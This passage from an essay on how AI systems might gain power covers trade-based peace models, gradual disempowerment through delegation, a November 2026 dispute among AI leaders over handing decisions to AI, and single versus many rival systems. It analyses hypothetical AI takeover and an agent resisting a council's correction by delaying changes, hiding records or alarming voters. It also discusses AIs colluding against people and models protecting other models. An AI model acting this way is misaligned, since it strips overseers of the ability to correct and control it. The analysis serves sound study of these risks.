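Some evidence supports the general idea. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In *Instrumental Choices*, AI agents took forbidden shortcuts much less often when the official procedure could get them what they needed. But those agents owned nothing and were only trying to finish office tasks. Trade also does not always prevent war between people, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners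 when they went to war in 1914.

### Would trade keep the peace?

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued later gains less, they would generally need more trades before peace became the better choice. But enough impatience removes the advantage of peace. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so a surprise attack is still better. At 0.05 per cent, the series is worth 6,000 and trade is better. A small risk after each trade that the relationship will end has the same effect as impatience.

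Trade also doesn't stop a side from attacking if it expects to be attacked, because it would get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace and war are both stable outcomes in their final model, and hope that legal rights would signal to each side that the other intends to trade.

The most obvious objection is that an AI with money could buy weapons, computing power or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a much stronger AI would lose the benefits of trade and risk heavy damage if it attacked. They would also make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They expect rights to make little difference to AI systems too weak to threaten anyone or so strong that they need nothing from people. For systems in between, they think rights would reduce the danger more often than increase it.

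That reply is about violent conflict, and it is a weaker reason to rule out AI systems seeking power through lawful politics. An AI that could own property and sign contracts could hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and pay for campaigns, even if it could not vote. Trade might therefore discourage it from attacking people but also give it the means to govern them.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour of computing time either producing research worth 1,000 dollars or inspecting a server hall, which would take a person ten hours. The AI is faster, but doing the inspection means giving up 1,000 dollars' worth of research, so it gains by paying a person any smaller amount to do it instead.

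This doesn't guarantee that people could live on their wages. If the energy that supports a person for those ten hours could power two extra hours of computing, the AI could use it to produce research worth 2,000 dollars and would do better without the person. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if an AI's work were limited by something that people need to survive.

Finally, the model treats humanity as one player, but companies make their own decisions. A company that switches off an AI gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. A treaty between humanity and AI would achieve little if any developer could break it for profit, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein want the rules to be law.

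### Power without a fight

People may also give AI systems power because the systems make good decisions. Patel thinks power rests largely on authority and trust, and he expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary competition. An AI that earned trust by being useful would not need to deceive anyone to gain power.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that handing work to AI systems could end with people losing control of their institutions. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. These people have influence because they can strike, refuse orders or leave. As AI systems take over the work, people lose this influence, even if no AI ever seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument to the economy,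 culture and the state, and expect a loss of influence in one to speed up losses in the others. For example, owners of automated firms could use their wealth to shape laws in ways that favour further automation.

The city could go through this process one sensible decision at a time. The council lets the purchasing agent sign small contracts because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. It then raises the limit because committee meetings delay deliveries. When the clerks retire, nobody replaces them. A neighbouring city that keeps its committee pays more for road salt, and its voters complain. Suppose the council takes 20 such steps, each of which seems minor but cuts the city's chance of being able to manage without the agent by 10 per cent. After all of them, that chance is only 12 per cent.

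This would not necessarily leave people powerless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. If Salib and Goldstein are right about comparative advantage, human work could also keep its value for a long time. People can also have political influence without working. Pensioners, for example, are a powerful group in many democracies because they vote.

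The example of pensioners is only partly reassuring, because they live in states that still depend on other people's work. If a government got its revenue from automated firms and used machines as its police, it could ignore an election at much less risk to itself. Still, Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends not only on automation but also on people losing their votes, their property and their ability to organise, or no longer using them effectively.

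Loyal AI advisers might also warn people of the danger, for example by telling the council that it was becoming dependent on its agent. But the council might still hand over the next decision if it expected neighbouring cities to do the same and draw away its businesses. The cities would need an agreement on which decisions to leave to humans, and AI advisers might help them negotiate one.

### The dispute of November 2026

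AI company leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said earlier that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

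Supporters of handing over such decisions point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

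Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that people should not give up legitimate government or the right to decide for themselves for the sake of efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

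The executives' stated positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since all of them oppose letting AI govern. But governing is hard to separate from completing tasks. Whoever buys road salt for a whole city, for example, also decides which firms prosper and whose streets the ploughs can clear first. A council could delegate many such tasks to an AI without ever voting to let it govern.

The comparison with self-driving cars also works better for decisions where people agree on what a good result is. Nearly everyone thinks crashes are bad, and researchers can count them. But voters disagree about whether a clinic matters more than a bus route, so researchers can't use statistics to show that an AI has chosen the right budget. Even if the AI could predict the effects of each budget better than any councillor, that wouldn't by itself give it the right to choose between them.

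People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A council that cannot understand its agent's reasons can still vote, but mostly on whether to trust the agent.

### Taking decisions back

Handing decisions to an AI changes whether it would gain by trying to take power. An AI that already makes most of the decisions may have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries to take the rest. But if obeying already gets it 95 per cent of what it wants, it has no reason to try. It could work well for years, and people could reasonably conclude that it was safe.

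Suppose a new council then votes to restore the old limits, so that obeying would get the agent only 0.5. Its 90 per cent chance of success is now more than enough to justify resisting. It might delay the change, hide records or warn voters that the clinics will run out of supplies. A peaceful handover could therefore end in conflict when people try to reverse it, unless the agent also values accepting correction.

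The council could prepare for this by keeping the agent's chance of success low. If council staff ran purchasing by hand for one week every year, they would find out whether they still could, and the agent would have less to threaten them with. But the practice would cost money and might never seem necessary, so a council under pressure to save would be tempted to drop it.

### Which assumptions favour which outcome?

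Much of the disagreement about how AI might gain power comes from different assumptions about what people and AI know, want and can enforce.

| | Conflict | Bargaining | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI gets by obeying | Little, or it expects replacement | Some of what it wants | Most of what it wants, or it has no wish for power |
| What people know of its strength | They misjudge it | They can measure it | They see a useful tool and no rival |
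| How its strength grows | In large jumps that people see coming | Slowly, or under a cap | Through many small delegations |
| Whether promises bind | Nobody can enforce them | Courts or other powerful parties enforce them | Nobody thinks to ask for any |
| What people think of its work | They want to stop it | They want to trade with it | They prefer its decisions to their own |

A handover requires the least of the AI, because people can give it power even if it has no motive to seek it. Conflict requires an AI with goals opposed to people's, enough strength to have a real chance of winning, and some obstacle to a deal. A handover therefore seems more likely than conflict, but this doesn't show which would do more harm.

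### One dominant system or many rivals

A single dominant AI would have the most to gain from trying to seize power, because it would have the best chance of taking nearly everything. It would also be hard to hold to a promise, because no comparable power could punish it for breaking one. If there were many rival systems, each would have less chance of success, and those that profited from trading with people would have a reason to help stop a rival that attacked people.

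Having more systems also raises the chance that one of them will make a bid for power. If each of ten systems independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. Competition could also speed up a handover of power to AI systems, since a company or city that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose to one that replaces them.

Rival systems might join forces against people, but they would have to divide what they won. If five systems with incompatible goals shared power equally, each might achieve only 0.2 of what it wanted. Each could get 0.6 by obeying, so it would do better to obey even if victory were certain. The five would also have to trust one another's promises about the division, and each would have a reason to betray the others afterwards.

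Five copies of one system with the same goal have neither problem, because a victory for any of them achieves the goal they all share. Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies could act as a single decision-maker if they shared a goal and could coordinate. Goldstein therefore proposes using AI systems with many different designs, which might have more trouble coordinating. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate.

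A city can buy several AI products without getting several systems that might check one another. If its purchasing agent, its auditor and the council's adviser all run on the same model, they may share the same hidden goal. Using models with different designs may not be enough to make them check one another, since some models have acted to protect other models in experiments.
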